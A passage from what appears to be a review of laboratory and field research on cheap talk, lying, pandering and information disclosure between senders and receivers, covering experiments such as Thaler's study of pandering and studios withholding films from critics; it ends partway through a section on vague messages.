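In the investment game that Sheremeta and Shields ran, described earlier, 60 percent of senders called an unfavourable state favourable, and 67 percent of receivers invested when they heard a favourable message. Put side by side, the two figures suggest gullibility. But the favourable message also came from almost every sender who saw a favourable state. If a share *q* of senders lie about the unfavourable state, an investment after a favourable message returns on average

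$18 × 1/(1 + *q*)

Following a message is a mistake only if lies are common enough to cancel the gains from true messages. Here, the expected payoff from following exceeds the $10 that the receiver could keep as long as *q*, the share of senders who lie, is below 0.8. The actual share was 0.6, whereas equilibrium theory assumes that all senders would lie.

On average, subjects' forecasts of how often senders would lie were close to the truth. Sheremeta and Shields also tested whether each subject's own forecasts explained the choice to invest. Subjects who expected more honesty about the favourable state invested more often. Those who expected more lying about the unfavourable state, which should worry an investor more, invested less often, but this effect was not statistically significant. Together with the 19 investors whose own predictions did not favour investing, this suggests that the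 group profited from its trust even though most members had not worked out why they should.

People also did not simply assume that others would act as they did. A subject who lied as a sender, and who expected everyone else to lie, should have kept his money as a receiver. But 26 of the 60 subjects made a choice as receiver that was not the best reply to their own behavior as sender. The authors sum this up by saying that liars do believe. They were arguing against an earlier market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, in which sellers could describe an asset before buyers bid for it. Buyers often bid more than the asset was worth after hearing an optimistic description, so trust did lose money in that market.

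Whether receivers benefit from trusting messages seems to depend on the size of the conflict of interest. In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers could earn 72 points by ignoring messages. They earned well above that at every bias except the largest, which was half the length of the scale. In Minozzi and Woon's game, a receiver who always chose 0 would miss the state by 50 on average. When senders and receivers moved in turn, receivers missed by about 40 with the smaller bias and about 49 with the larger one. Messages still carried information with the larger bias, but receivers gained almost nothing from it.

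Experiments in which receivers don't know the sender's incentive can't show whether they would discount enough if they did. In Uri Gneezy's 2005 study of deception, one of the best known in the field, senders always gained from misleading the receiver. But Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* that the receivers were not aware of this conflict. Their trust therefore shows what people assume about a stranger's motives when nobody has told them.

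### Why senders reveal more than they should

Receivers can profit from messages in these games only because senders overcommunicate, meaning that their messages reveal more than equilibrium predicts. At the largest bias Cai and Wang tested, equilibrium predicts no correlation between message and state, but the actual correlation was 0.39. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) reran a five-state game from Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) with Taiwanese subjects and again found overcommunication.

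There are three competing explanations for senders' excess honesty: some dislike lying, some care what the receiver earns, and some don't think far enough ahead to see that an honest-looking message is a poor strategy. In 2007, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz favoured the first, citing a norm of truth-telling. The explanation matters for receivers because a sender who dislikes lying may stay fairly honest even with experience, while one who failed to think ahead may learn to exploit a trusting receiver.

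Sheremeta and Shields have the clearest evidence against a purely strategic explanation of senders' honesty. Of the 24 senders who admitted an unfavourable state, 23 expected receivers to invest more often after a favourable message, so they told the truth even though they expected lying to pay. To find out why, the researchers had subjects choose how to divide small sums with a stranger. Sixteen subjects preferred $2 each to $3 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, and 11 of them were honest senders, compared with 13 of the other 43. Sheremeta and Shields therefore attribute 11 of the 24 honest choices to concern for others and 13 to a dislike of lying.

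That split overstates the role of concern for others. About 30 percent of the subjects who did not mind being ahead were also honest, so roughly five of the 11 would probably have told the truth anyway. The division task helps to explain the honesty of the other six or so.

Lafky and colleagues attribute most of the honesty to strategic thinking, though senders in their game seldom expected honesty to reduce their payoffs. Their subjects' written advice does show that both senders' and receivers' beliefs were far from equilibrium. Only a few senders expected receivers to behave as equilibrium predicts, and at most half of the receivers expected senders to. The two experiments are compatible if people rarely reason all the way to equilibrium and some also refuse to lie when lying would be profitable.

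Another result is hard to explain by limited reasoning. Minozzi and Woon found that senders gave more away when they had to plan for every state in advance. They had expected the opposite, because planning would make senders think harder about how receivers would react. Minozzi and Woon suspect that subjects follow simple rules, such as saying "High" for any number above zero, and that asking for a complete plan encourages such rules. Cai and Wang ruled out another possibility, that receivers defer to senders as experts. Overcommunication hardly changed when they gave senders a signal that was sometimes wrong.

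Caring about how much others earn can also make senders less informative. In Cabrales and colleagues' game, the sender sometimes earns the same whatever the receiver does, but the truth would let the receiver earn more than the sender. Many senders in this position misled the receiver. The researchers attribute this to envy, since a model that combined a dislike of lying with feelings about relative earnings best fitted about 40 percent of subjects, while plain self-interest best fitted about 30 percent. A receiver who considers only what the sender stands to gain would take such a message at face value.

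Lafky and colleagues cite work by Matthias Sutter, who found that a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. Researchers who count every true message as honest will therefore overstate how many senders want to inform the receiver.

### Repetition and habits

Receivers in Cai and Wang's longest session did not earn more with practice, although losing money by trusting badly would give them a reason to improve. In that session, 32 subjects played 31 rounds at the largest bias and saw the true state after each one. Receivers earned 68 points on average in the first five rounds and 62 in the last six, with no clear trend in between.

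Receivers had little chance to learn from their results. Each subject was a receiver in only about half the rounds, and a receiver's earnings varied by about 43 points from one round to the next. Over 15 rounds, chance alone would move her average by about 11 points, so she could hardly notice that her way of reading messages was lowering it by six. She also faced a different sender each time and saw only her own pair's results. Senders may find learning easier. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon 2016), where two senders addressed the same receiver, senders exaggerated more over time.

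Subjects may also bring habits of trust into the laboratory, since most people spend their days talking to colleagues and friends who have little reason to mislead them. Ioannidis (2022) tested this in *Habitual Communication* by creating habits during the experiment. Subjects first played 30 rounds in which the sender's and receiver's interests either almost coincided or clashed. In the next 30 rounds, they faced a new situation with partly aligned interests, either in every round or in only 10 rounds chosen at random.

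When the new situation was permanent, subjects adapted quickly and their earlier experience made no difference. When it arose only occasionally, those who had started with shared interests passed on more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and those who had started with conflict passed on less. A lasting taste for honesty or lying should have affected behavior in both cases, so Ioannidis attributes the effect to inattention. The subjects who stuck to their old strategy also decided faster, scored lower on a test of reflective thinking and earned slightly less.

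Ioannidis's experiment qualifies the result in Cai and Wang's table, where receivers adjusted almost perfectly to the sender's bias. Two of Cai and Wang's three main sessions kept the bias fixed, and the third used each bias for only a few rounds but displayed it on the screen. Outside the laboratory, a sender's incentive may change for a single conversation without announcement, as when a shop pays a commission on one brand for a week. Ioannidis's results suggest that people are most likely to miss that kind of change, even if they would handle a permanent one well.

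### Free text and harder replies

Almost all of these experiments restrict senders to a few numbers or words, which might itself cause overcommunication, because a sender who must name a number can't be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 subjects. Senders used a slider for the message in half of the sessions and an open text box in the other half. The state again ran from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted the receiver to overshoot it by 80 in the first 15 rounds and by 40 in the next 15.

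The authors expected free text to reduce overcommunication, but it appears to have increased it. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers, though the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only three sessions of each kind. Incentives still had an effect in both formats, as receivers' actions were closer to the state when the bias was smaller.

Senders gained most from the change. At the larger bias, they earned about $1.16 more per round with text than with numbers, while receivers earned about 14 cents more, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Better-informed receivers should normally earn more. Part of the explanation may be that with numbers alone, some receivers chose actions that were bad for both sides, either below the true state or above even what the sender wanted. Text led to fewer such choices, but it also gave senders room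 to persuade.

None of these designs can show whether receivers who discount too little believe that senders are honest, or know that they aren't but miscalculate how much to discount their messages. Fries and Parra (2025), in *Cheap talk and honesty*, registered an experiment in April 2025 that would separate the two explanations. A receiver guesses a secret number from 1 to 7 after getting advice from a sender. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. The three treatments, with about 70 receivers planned for each, vary whether the sender can report the true number and how hard it is for receivers to work out a sophisticated reply. If guesses remain too high when the sender cannot report the truth, the reason cannot be that receivers believe he is honest. If guesses fall when the reply is easier to work out, receivers understood the sender's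 incentive and had trouble only with the inference.

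## Do receivers notice when senders are paid to be rated truthful?

In the games so far, the sender usually wanted the receiver to take a particular action, such as buying a bicycle or choosing a higher number. Other senders mainly want to be believed. Thaler gives the example of Facebook, which began letting users report news as false in 2015 and by 2018 was giving users a credibility score. Such a user gains when readers think he is telling the truth, much as language model training rewards answers that raters find convincing.

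Paying senders to be rated truthful can lead them to distort their messages, even though the obvious way to seem truthful is to tell the truth. If receivers believe some claims more easily than others, a sender can improve his rating by pandering, which means shifting his message towards what they already believe or want to believe. Thaler's *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, mentioned earlier for how it measures trust, tests whether senders do this and whether receivers expect it. The detailed figures come from the 2023 version. The 2025 version draws the same conclusions, and EconPapers' *Details about Michael Thaler* still lists it only as a working paper.

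### The task and the payments

In September 2021, Thaler recruited 750 American social media users, half leaning Democratic and half Republican, and randomly assigned them in equal numbers to be senders or receivers. Most questions asked whether a number was above or below a target. In one, receivers read that US citizens in Texas had a violent felony rate of 213 per 100,000, and judged how likely it was that the rate for undocumented immigrants was higher. The sender learned that it was lower, then told the receiver either that it was greater than 213 or that it was less. Other questions covered gun laws, wages and the media, and a few were neutral, such as one about the geographic center of the United States.

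For each political question, Thaler decided in advance which answer each party's supporters would rather believe. He also used two targets, each with a different correct answer. The true felony rate for undocumented immigrants was 96, so the correct answer was "less" when the target was 213 and "greater" when it was 90. Because he also matched senders with receivers at random, chance determined whether the truth suited the receiver's party.

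Senders chose a message for each of eleven beliefs, from 0 to 100 percent, that the receiver might have stated beforehand (the strategy method). This let them tell the truth to a receiver who already leaned towards it and lie to one who did not. About two-thirds of the time, senders also knew the receiver's party.

One group of senders earned points equal to the receiver's rating, so a message that the receiver thought 70 percent likely to be true earned 70 points. A second group earned nothing from their messages, and senders in a third group competed with one another. Points determined a subject's chance of winning $100 instead of $10, but only ten subjects would win anything. On average, a sender who was always believed would therefore earn at most $1.20 more than one who was never believed.

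Receivers rated both possible messages under the scoring rule explained earlier, so a rating of 60 percent earned 84 points if the message was true and 64 if it was false. Only receivers matched with paid senders read, on each rating page, that the sender would have a better chance of a bonus if he sent a message they believed. Before learning which role they would play, all subjects had practised both under the incentives that would apply later.

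### How payment affected messages and ratings

Unpaid senders chose the false message about 21 percent of the time on political questions. Payment increased that share by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third, but receivers' ratings hardly changed.

| Effect of paying the sender (standard error) | Senders' truthfulness, in points | Receivers' ratings, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −7.3 (2.5) | +0.3 (1.2) |
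| When the truth or the message went against the receiver's party | −10.7 (3.7) | −1.1 (1.8) |

The extra lies were mostly pandering. Among receivers with the same prior belief, paid senders chose the false message 7.1 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the true message did. The difference for unpaid senders was half a point. Paid senders also pandered to receivers' prior beliefs, lying about 25 points more often to those who were sure of the false answer than to those who were sure of the true one.

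Thaler attributes the increase in lying to questions on which the false answer suited the receiver's party, but those made up only a third of the choices. On the other political questions, payment still increased lying by about 5 points, though with a wide margin of error. This accounts for nearly half of the total increase. Pandering to receivers' prior beliefs could explain part of the effect on these other questions.

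Receivers gave paid senders' messages an average rating of 60 percent when the messages suited the receiver's party and 49 percent when they didn't. A sender who always told receivers what suited their party would have averaged 60 points, only about 5 more than one who always told the truth. Senders expected the gap in ratings to be 30 points, even among receivers with no prior leaning. The actual gap of 11 points doesn't prove that receivers were biased, because they already thought the answer that suited their party was more likely before they saw any message.

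### Why senders expected lies to work

Paid senders evidently thought that receivers would believe welcome messages more readily. They may have expected motivated reasoning, in which people distort their reading of evidence towards beliefs they would like to hold. Or they may have thought that receivers suspected senders of slanting the news against the receiver's party, which would make it sensible for receivers to give more credit to messages that favoured their party.

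A second experiment, using a method from Thaler (2024), *The Fake News Effect*, removed the alternative by having a computer write the messages. Fifty receivers first gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. The computer then showed them two messages, one saying the answer was higher than their guess and one saying it was lower, so by their own account each was equally likely to be true. Yet receivers picked the message that suited their party 38 percent of the time and the other 29 percent, and otherwise called the two equally likely. Since the computer had no motives to suspect, Thaler attributes the 9-point difference to motivated reasoning. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, look for the same tendency in how people interpret a sender's silence.

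Another 500 people acted as senders, but their choices never reached a receiver. They learned the correct answer and picked one of the computer's two messages, and half of them earned points if the receiver had believed the message they picked. These paid senders chose the false message about 8 percentage points more often than unpaid ones. They also chose it 14.5 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. On every political topic, more than half of senders accepted slightly lower pay to be sure of learning the receiver's party, but fewer than half did so on neutral topics.

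Senders therefore pander because they expect wishful thinking, and they are roughly right about its size. They predicted a difference of 12.5 points, and the actual difference was 9. The second experiment doesn't test whether receivers anticipate pandering, because its receivers had no sender.

In the main experiment, competing senders earned points if the receiver judged them more truthful than a rival over the whole study. They lied only 2.7 percentage points more often than unpaid senders, and their messages did not clearly favour the receiver's party. Thaler infers that rewarding people for seeming truthful overall does less harm than rewarding them for each message that seems true. But the standard error of the difference in lying was 3.7 percentage points, so competition might have increased lying as much as rewarding each message did, or not at all.

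### How a receiver can expect the truth from a sender who panders

Thaler explains the receivers' failure with a model in which senders and receivers disagree about how biased receivers are. The sender's payoff is the receiver's rating, a number between 0 and 1, plus 0.1 for telling the truth, which the sender values for its own sake. The receiver wants to rate accurately but also likes to believe good news. If she thinks a welcome message has probability *b* of being true and rates it *a*, the derivative of her payoff with respect to *a* is 2(*b* − *a*) + λ, where λ is the strength of her bias. Her best rating is therefore *b* + λ/2, up to a maximum of 1. For unwelcome messages, it is *b* − λ/2.

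Suppose the sender thinks λ is 0.3, while the receiver thinks it is 0.1 and assumes the sender agrees. Thaler bases this disagreement on psychological research in which people consider themselves less biased than others. Suppose also that the receiver expects the truth, so *b* is 1 for both messages. When the truth is unwelcome, the sender and receiver evaluate the sender's options differently.

| | Value to the sender of telling the unwelcome truth | Value to the sender of a welcome lie |
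|---|---|---|
| As the sender sees it (λ = 0.3) | 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95 | 1.00 |
| As the receiver thinks he sees it (λ = 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 | 1.00 |

The sender lies when the truth is unwelcome, while the receiver is confident that he won't. He tells the truth when it is welcome, so he sends the welcome message in every case. She should therefore keep her prior belief, but she believes the message completely. If she is right about her own bias, the sender has also made a mistake, because the truth would have earned him 1.05.

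Thaler calls this combination of strategies a motivated equilibrium. It requires the value of honesty, divided by the weight that the sender puts on ratings, to be between λ/2 as the receiver sees it and λ/2 as the sender sees it. With these numbers, the weight must be between about 0.67 and 2. Below that range the sender would tell the truth, and above it the receiver too would realise that the sender was better off being dishonest. The model therefore implies that receivers overlook moderate incentives but notice large ones. Thaler tested only one rate of pay for ratings, so his experiment can't confirm this.

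The model explains the lack of change in ratings better than it explains their level. Receivers in the model expect complete honesty, whereas the real receivers gave paid senders' messages an average rating of about 55 percent. The same numbers also allow other equilibria, including one in which the sender always sends the welcome message and the receiver knows it. The model shows that receivers can reason consistently and still miss the incentive, but not that the real receivers missed it this way.

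### Did receivers overlook the incentive?

Receivers are unlikely to have noticed the incentive and rated senders generously anyway out of kindness. They could have raised a sender's pay with little loss to themselves, since a receiver who believed a message with probability 0.72 but reported 0.79 lost about half a point on average and gave the sender seven. But receivers' separate predictions of senders' truthfulness, which did not affect any sender's earnings, did not differ significantly between the paid and unpaid conditions either. In a survey afterwards, paid senders said they had relied less on the truth and more on the receiver's party than unpaid senders did, but receivers' answers about senders showed no significant difference of this kind.

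Receivers did respond to the sender's party. They rated political messages from members of their own party 6 points more likely to be true, and senders were in fact 5 points more truthful towards fellow party members. That is close to the right adjustment, although some receivers may just have favoured their own side. Party was also easier to notice than pay. Under Thaler's registered plan, what receivers learned about the sender's party varied from question to question, but each receiver faced only one payment scheme. Receivers who had seen both schemes might have reacted to the difference.

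Receivers were not credulous either. Paid senders told the truth a little over 70 percent of the time, well above the average rating of 55 percent. The comparison is rough because receivers rated both messages, including the one the sender was less likely to send. For example, if senders tell the truth 72 percent of the time whatever the answer, a Bayesian with no prior leaning should rate both messages at 72 percent, but one who is 80 percent sure of one answer should rate them at 91 and 39 percent, which average 65.

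The rule for paying receivers may have lowered their ratings further. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* showed receivers a table of the points each rating would earn and converted points into chances of a prize. *Belief Elicitation* (2020) tested a rule of this type by asking people to report probabilities they had been given. When participants were given full information about the incentives, only 15 percent consistently reported the truth, and the false reports were too cautious. Some of the apparent distrust in Thaler's experiment may therefore come from how receivers reported their beliefs, and the same caution could hide part of their response to the senders' incentive.

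The null result is precise enough to rule out a large response by receivers, but not a small one. With a standard error of 1.2, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in ratings to a rise of nearly 3. The full correction would be a fall of 7.3 points for a receiver with no prior leaning and about 6 for one who is 80 percent sure of an answer. The data rule out even half of either correction. On questions that went against the receiver's party, the margin of error is wider and allows a fall of up to 4.6 points, which is still less than half of the change in truthfulness.

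A smaller response is still a serious possibility because the ratings were so low. A fully cursed receiver, who keeps her prior belief whatever she hears, would give two opposite messages ratings that add up to 100 percent. For a Bayesian with no prior leaning, the total would be about 143. Thaler's receivers averaged 109, as if they had mostly restated what they already thought. Under the formula for cursed beliefs, that total corresponds to a χ of nearly 0.8. A receiver with that χ would lower her ratings by only about 1.5 points in response to the extra lying, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably. But she would also adjust by only about one point for the sender's party, and the actual adjustment was six.

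On either account, receivers showed incentive neglect, not gullibility. The accounts differ on the remedy. Pointing out the incentive could help receivers who had overlooked it, but would do little for those who had hardly considered the sender.

The strategy method may have encouraged receivers to focus on the factual question and ignore the sender, because they had to imagine each message in turn with the question still in front of them. The method is less of a concern for senders. In four later rounds about quotations from Joe Biden and Donald Trump, senders chose a single message without knowing the receiver's prior belief. Paid senders lied 21 points more often when the lie suited the receiver's party, while unpaid senders again showed almost no difference.

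The practice round gave subjects no experience of political pandering, because its question was whether the center of the United States lies more than 90 degrees west. Receivers also learned the correct answers only at the end, so they could not discover during the experiment that paid senders lied more.

Political topics may be especially difficult for receivers because their own strong views distract them from the sender's motives. These topics may also have made lying easier. On one gun-law question, the true number of Australian homicides was 318.6 a year and the target was 320, so the false message was barely false. The study therefore leaves open how receivers behave when they have no stake in the answer. Thaler's main preregistered hypotheses were all about senders, and receivers' ratings were a secondary outcome, which is another reason to replicate the study.

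### What senders think will persuade

Wanting to be believed made senders less honest in Thaler's experiment but more honest in another. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and the other an invented one. Senders earned $10 for each video that convinced a receiver. They expected receivers to believe 67 percent of the true videos and 51 percent of the false ones. Receivers actually believed 56 percent and 52 percent, so telling the truth gave senders almost no advantage.

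The researchers then let 276 other students choose which kind of video to record. When a convincing lie paid twice as much as a convincing truth, 33 percent chose to lie, compared with 81 percent when lying paid twice as much whether or not anyone believed it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people often tell the truth because they overestimate how persuasive it is.

That belief can explain only part of the difference. If these students had the same expectations as the earlier ones, a lie gave them a 51 percent chance of the double payment, and the truth gave them a 67 percent chance of the single one. Lying would still have paid about one and a half times as much on average, yet two-thirds of senders told the truth. Some may have disliked the risk, and others may have been willing to record a false video but not to earn money by actually deceiving someone.

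Senders in the two experiments had different reasons to expect a lie to succeed or fail. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's senders had to speak on camera, where a liar may fear that his face will show that he is lying. Thaler's senders only selected a sentence, and they knew what the receiver believed and often which party she supported. An incentive to be believed encourages honesty when senders expect the truth to sound convincing, but it encourages pandering when they expect receivers to resist the truth.

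Even unbiased receivers may find the truth unconvincing. Thaler also cites work by Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020) on people who lie to appear honest for reasons unrelated to motivated reasoning. Suppose people flip a coin ten times in private and earn a dollar for every head they report. Nine in ten report honestly, and the rest always claim ten heads. Ten heads come up only about once in 1,024 attempts, so fewer than one in a hundred claims of ten are true, and receivers are right to doubt them. Someone who really gets ten heads and cares about his reputation may therefore report eight.

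The same logic could explain why Thaler's paid senders pandered to receivers' prior beliefs as well as to their politics. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied reporters who wanted evaluators to think they were well informed. The reporters told the truth more often when the facts were more uncertain beforehand, since an accurate report was then less likely to sound wrong. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed reporters always told the truth.

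Senders who want to persuade can also become vaguer. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments in which an incentive to persuade made senders 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to describe an estimate in words instead of giving the number. Words left senders more room to slant the message, and receivers were persuaded.

A receiver who knows that a sender wants to be believed therefore cannot tell whether to trust him less unless she also knows what he thinks will convince her. Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment adjusted well to the sender's bias, but the screen showed them that he wanted a higher number and by how much. Thaler's receivers had to work out for themselves whether a bonus for seeming truthful would make senders more or less truthful. Some may have assumed more and others less, in which case their adjustments would have cancelled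 out in the average.

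## Do receivers draw the right conclusion when a sender withholds information?

Unlike the senders discussed so far, many real senders cannot lie freely, but they can leave things out. A restaurant owner who forges a hygiene certificate risks prosecution, while one who simply doesn't display a bad certificate may be within the law. His customers then have to work out why he hasn't shown them a certificate, rather than discount a false claim.

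In theory, receivers should find it easier to interpret a sender's silence than to interpret cheap talk. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that senders who can prove what they know will end up revealing it, even when it is unflattering. This argument is now known as unravelling.

### Why silence should mean the worst grade

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. Owners can display their certificates for free, and they earn more if customers think their grades are higher. If nobody displays a certificate, customers expect the average grade, 3. An owner with a 5 earns more by displaying his certificate, and once all the owners with 5s do so, the average of the remaining grades falls to 2.5.

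| Grades still hidden | Average grade behind a missing certificate | Best hidden grade, which gains from display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

A restaurant owner with a grade of 2 benefits at first from hiding it, because customers assume he has a 3. As the better restaurants display their grades, customers expect less of those that don't. Once only 1s and 2s are hiding, he does better by displaying his 2. A customer who sees no certificate should therefore conclude that the grade is 1. The same reasoning applies to vague claims. Hagenbach and Saucet give the example of a label that says at least half of the ingredients are organic. If the seller could prove a higher share if it were true, the buyer should assume that exactly half are organic.

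The argument works only if nobody can fake a certificate, showing one is free, and every owner is known to have one. If some restaurants are still waiting for an inspection, a missing certificate doesn't prove that the grade is 1. Customers must also notice that the certificate is missing, realise that the owner chose not to show it, and either work through the whole argument or know its conclusion from experience.

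When customers stop reasoning early, some owners have a reason to withhold information. In the next table, an owner withholds information only if customers would think less of him if he disclosed it.

| Grade customers expect when they see no certificate | Owners who hide | True average of the hidden grades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (they ignore the owner's choice) | 1s and 2s | 1.5 |
| 2.25 (they are half cursed) | 1s and 2s | 1.5 |
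| 1.5 (they expect 1s and 2s to hide) | 1s | 1 |
| 1 (they reason to the end) | 1s, who no longer gain from it | 1 |

The half-cursed customers give equal weight to the overall average of 3 and the true average of 1.5, so they guess 2.25. Their error is half that of customers who ignore the owner's choice, but the same restaurants hide, because an owner with a 2 hides as long as customers' average guess is above 2. Customers could therefore become considerably more sceptical without any effect on disclosure. A small further change that took their guess below 2 would then lead every owner with a 2 to disclose.

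### What receivers make of a blank message

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in the laboratory. The sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or leave the message blank, but could not misreport it. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed a higher number, and the receiver earned more when the guess was closer to the true number.

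Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank messages. Their guesses followed their own stated beliefs closely, so they erred mainly in what they believed about senders who left the message blank. By contrast, many receivers in the investment game described earlier made choices that their own predictions didn't support.

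*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) uses the numbers and payoffs from that experiment, and the payoffs help to explain why senders would exploit the mistake. Suppose the number is 1. If the receiver guesses 1, she earns 110 points and the sender loses 29. If she guesses 3, they both earn 57. Her mistake lowers her payoff by 53 points and raises his by about 86, so he has more reason to study how she reacts to silence than she has to correct her mistake.

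Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. In Cai and Wang's cheap-talk game, feedback about the true state did not help receivers, because chance made their mistakes hard to notice. Receivers should find it easier to learn about silence. Suppose blank messages come equally often from senders with a 1 and senders with a 2, and a receiver always guesses 2.5 when the message is blank. The true number is below her guess every time, so she should notice the mistake within a handful of rounds. Outside the laboratory, though, a diner may eat at a restaurant for years without learning its hygiene grade.

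Montero and Sheth tested two other possible remedies, without feedback. Each sender faced two receivers over 30 rounds. In one treatment, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner and the number as a food hygiene rating, which might make the reason for hiding it more obvious. Neither change significantly affected receivers' guesses, and receivers overestimated the hidden numbers in every treatment. The restaurant story led senders to expect more scepticism but did not affect how much they disclosed overall.

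Senders were also partly responsible for the missing information. Montero and Sheth found that senders with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often, given how receivers actually guessed.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, report preliminary results that show roughly how much each side contributes to the failure. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing two blue balls and one red one. The receiver won $2 for guessing its color, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. In some sessions the sender could report either color or say nothing, while in others he could only report the true color or say nothing. He also announced a plan beforehand for what to report, but in the sessions closest to ordinary cheap talk and disclosure, he had to follow it only one time in five.

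Theory predicts a correlation of 0 between the ball and the guess when senders can lie, and 1 when they can't. The actual correlations were 0.09 and 0.80. Receivers understood the difference between the two rules, since they guessed red after 97 percent of red reports when senders had to be truthful and after 37 percent when senders could lie. With truthful senders, a Bayesian receiver would have achieved a correlation of 0.89. By that measure, senders caused slightly more than half of the shortfall from 1, and receivers caused the rest.

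The right response to a blank message, however, depends on when the sender leaves it blank. In other sessions, the sender's announced plan was always binding, which changed what he should do. Out of 30 draws, about 10 are red and 20 are blue. Suppose he commits to revealing half of the blue balls and none of the red ones. A blank message then covers 10 red balls and 10 blue ones, so a receiver may as well guess red. If she does, he wins 20 times out of 30. If he instead revealed every red ball and none of the blue ones, a receiver who understood his plan would guess red only 10 times. About half of the senders' plans roughly resembled the first plan, while a third were nearly the opposite. A receiver who had simply learned to treat silence as bad news would misread the first plan.

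### Films that critics have not seen

Hollywood studios usually show films to critics before release but occasionally withhold one, which the industry calls a cold opening. If audiences reasoned as the theory requires, they would assume a withheld film was terrible, and studios would gain nothing from hiding it. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more at the American box office than comparable reviewed films.

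They give more detail in a second paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013). Of 1,414 films widely released in the United States from 2000 to 2009, studios withheld 163. Critics later gave these an average score of about 30 out of 100, compared with about 50 for all films. The regressions adjust for quality, budget, advertising, genre, the fame of the cast and other factors. Their estimates, converted into percentages, imply the following differences in revenue between withheld and reviewed films.

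| Years | Share of films withheld | Extra revenue in the opening weekend | Extra revenue over the whole American run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 6% | 6% (not statistically significant) | 13% (not statistically significant) |
| 2006–2009 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| All years | 10% | 23% | 34% |

Audiences also seem to have been disappointed by withheld films, which IMDb users rated about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality. In Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had appeared, withholding was less strongly associated with revenue. We would expect both patterns if some people inferred nothing from the missing reviews.

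But Brown and colleagues warn that the association may not be causal, because studios choose which films to withhold. Comparing withheld films only with reviewed films that were similarly likely to be withheld gives an even larger difference for the whole decade, but no significant difference for 2000–2005. Studios might also withhold bad films that have some other attraction, such as an excellent trailer. Brown and colleagues argue that studios would then advertise these films more, but heavier advertising was associated with lower revenue among withheld films. This argument isn't decisive, because a good trailer need not cost more than a bad one.

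The timing of the extra revenue also doesn't fit well with the theory that audiences were fooled. Critics' scores for withheld films were available by the Monday after release, and people who had seen a film could warn their friends, so any advantage from hiding its quality should have faded. Yet the estimated advantage was no smaller over the whole run than in the opening weekend, even though withheld films earned about half of their money after that weekend. The margins of error are wide, and a strong opening may help a film for weeks afterwards, but the same pattern would also appear if withheld films had some appeal that the estimates don't account for.

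Studios also did not behave as if audiences were easy to fool. If people assumed that every unreviewed film was average, a studio should withhold every film that was worse than average, or about half of its releases, but studios withheld only a tenth. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios initially overestimated their audiences and gradually corrected this mistake, which would explain why withholding became more common. Alternatively, withholding may have been less profitable than the regression estimates imply.

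### Overlooking what is missing

Filmgoers may not have noticed that the reviews were missing, so they may never have wondered why a studio was hiding a film. Brown and colleagues accept that many probably didn't know whether critics had seen it. Failing to notice that reviews are missing is a different mistake from noticing and misjudging the reason.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tests whether people account for missing information when they don't have to infer a sender's motives. Participants estimated the average of a set of numbers after seeing only some of them, selected by a rule they knew. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers they saw. Further treatments suggested that many of these people did not even think of the missing numbers, and that the mistake was more common when the problem required more complex calculations.

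Suppose six people score a restaurant out of 10, and a website publishes only scores above 5. A reader sees four scores of 8 and knows that two are missing, so the missing scores must be 5 or lower. If she guesses that they average 3, she should estimate the overall average at (4 × 8 + 2 × 3)/6, or about 6.3. A reader who forgets about the missing scores will estimate 8, even if she understands how the website selects its scores.

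Montero and Sheth's receivers could hardly have overlooked the missing number, because they saw a blank space where it should have been and knew that the sender had chosen to leave it blank. They still guessed too high, so noticing that information is missing is not enough to draw the right conclusion from it. A rule that made restaurants post a sign saying "grade not displayed" if they don't display a certificate would help customers who hadn't noticed it was missing. It would do less for those who had noticed and thought the owner probably just hadn't bothered to put it up.

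### When the sceptical conclusion hurts

A receiver may also be able to interpret a vague message but dislike the conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet tested this with 2,000 games in which the sender could be vague but could not lie. In half of the treatments, the sender knew a rank based on the receiver's performance in an intelligence test, with some random noise. In the others, the rank had no particular meaning. In all treatments, receivers earned more for guessing the rank accurately.

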